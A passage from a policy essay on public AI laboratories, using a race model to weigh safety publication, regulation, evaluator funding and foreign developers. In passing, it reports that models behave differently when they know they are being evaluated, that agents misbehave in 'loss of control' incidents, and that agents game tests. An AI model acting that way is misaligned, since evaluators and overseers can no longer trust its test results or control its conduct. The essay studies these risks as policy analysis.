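In the earlier safety example, a cheaper method did more to change the private rival's behaviour than better-informed buyers or liability did. A public laboratory could offer the same help by publishing software that monitors AI agents, training data that makes models harder to misuse, and tests for dangerous behaviour. Private developers would have reason to adopt these methods if they cost less than their own, even if they did not care about the norm.

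Tsoy's result limits the benefit of free safety methods from a public laboratory. If a business wants 10 units of safety and the laboratory gives it 6, it may buy only 4 more, leaving the total at 10. The free methods raise the total only if they provide more safety than the business would have chosen, or make further safety cheap enough that it wants more.

Tests are harder to share than methods because a model that has learned to recognise a published test might pass it without being safe. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The laboratory could publish how a test works and share the questions only with evaluators.

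A public laboratory might find it easier than a private one to publish its failures. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A company that expects lawsuits over such incidents has a reason to record and publish as little as it can. A public developer could describe how its agents had misbehaved and what stopped them, provided its managers did not fear budget cuts.

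### Would another developer speed up the race?

Critics could argue that a government that builds its own frontier laboratory adds a competitor to a race that is already too fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

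In one version, the teams know each other's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its rival could cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader is secure only at 0.4 or below, because its rival can't cut safety below zero. The leader's lead therefore sets the limit on its caution:

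*leader's safety = lead over the next team*

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If skill levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third with two teams, one-quarter with three and one-sixth with five. The average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent to 75 percent and then to 83 percent.

These numbers depend on every team hating to lose. Suppose the private leader's skill is 0.9 and its private rival's is 0.5, and a public laboratory with a skill of 0.7 joins the race. If the public laboratory races like the others, the leader's margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. If it doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, it has no reason to cut safety to overtake the leader, and the chance stays at 60 percent.

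A public laboratory in the lead could lower the chance of disaster by committing in advance to full safety, although it would lose the race. Suppose its skill is 0.9 and a single private rival's is 0.7. In an ordinary race, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2. If it committed to full safety, the rival could win with any safety level below 0.8, and would choose one just under 0.8 because it also prefers to win more safely. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 20 percent.

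The reply to the objection therefore depends on whether a government would accept losing. Its ministers might accept losing to an American or European company, but they would probably be less willing to lose to one from a rival power. A public laboratory built to beat a foreign country would behave like any other racer in the model.

Safety also depends on which methods the laboratory publishes. Methods that make models more capable would help trailing teams catch up, reducing the leader's margin and therefore its safety. Publishing methods that only make models safer would avoid this problem, but some methods do both. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Tsoy counts as a safety method, also made chatbots far more useful.

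### The government as competitor and regulator

American regulators have been lenient towards public polluters, which suggests that a government that owned one AI laboratory and regulated the rest might favour its own. It might also write rules that suited its laboratory's methods, and companies would then have good reason to suspect that every safety rule was written for commercial advantage.

Anthropic and OpenAI already worry that evaluators working in their offices will carry secrets to rivals, and negotiators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Companies would worry more if the evaluators' employer also owned a competing laboratory, and they might share less information with that employer.

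The best reply is to have the same outside evaluators inspect the public laboratory and the private companies. An independent body could examine the public laboratory on the terms METR has at Anthropic, with the right to publish and to challenge redactions. The companies could see that the government's laboratory faced the same inspection they did, and the officials running it would not handle the companies' secrets. Like any regulator of a public firm, the evaluators would need their own budget.

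Funding evaluators is a problem with or without a public laboratory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year together. That is about a quarter of the budget that Sanders, Schneier and Eisen suggested for a public AI agency. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A government that mainly wanted independent information about private laboratories could therefore buy a good deal of it without building its own. But it would not learn how to build a frontier model safely, and it would have no other supplier if a company refused its terms.

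### Developers abroad

A national standard doesn't bind a developer in another country. The list of METR's evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* illustrates the difficulty. It marks those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as partnerships, and a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "No company involvement".

Evaluators could still examine the Chinese models, because their developers let anyone download them. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model's behavior by testing it, but nothing about how its developer secures its computers or what the developer's unreleased models do inside the company. A government can also apply its conditions to foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the European Union's AI Act does for foreign developers that offer their models there. A developer that sells only in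 its home market, or gives its model away, has less to lose by ignoring such rules.

Foreign developers also give domestic ones a reason to relax their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the right to lower their standards if competitors behaved worse, and foreign competitors will often meet that condition. A public laboratory could promise to keep its safeguards regardless of what others did, because falling behind would not bankrupt it. Its government owners might still sacrifice safety, as happened in China's state coal mines, which became deadlier when officials demanded more coal. A government that fears a foreign power may be quicker to cut corners than a company that fears losing customers.

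Foreign developers are most likely to adopt safety methods that are free. A foreign developer has no reason to care about a norm set in Washington or Brussels, but its customers complain when a chatbot misbehaves, and it loses money when an AI agent games a test. If a public laboratory publishes a cheaper way to prevent either problem, the developer can use it without agreeing to any norm.
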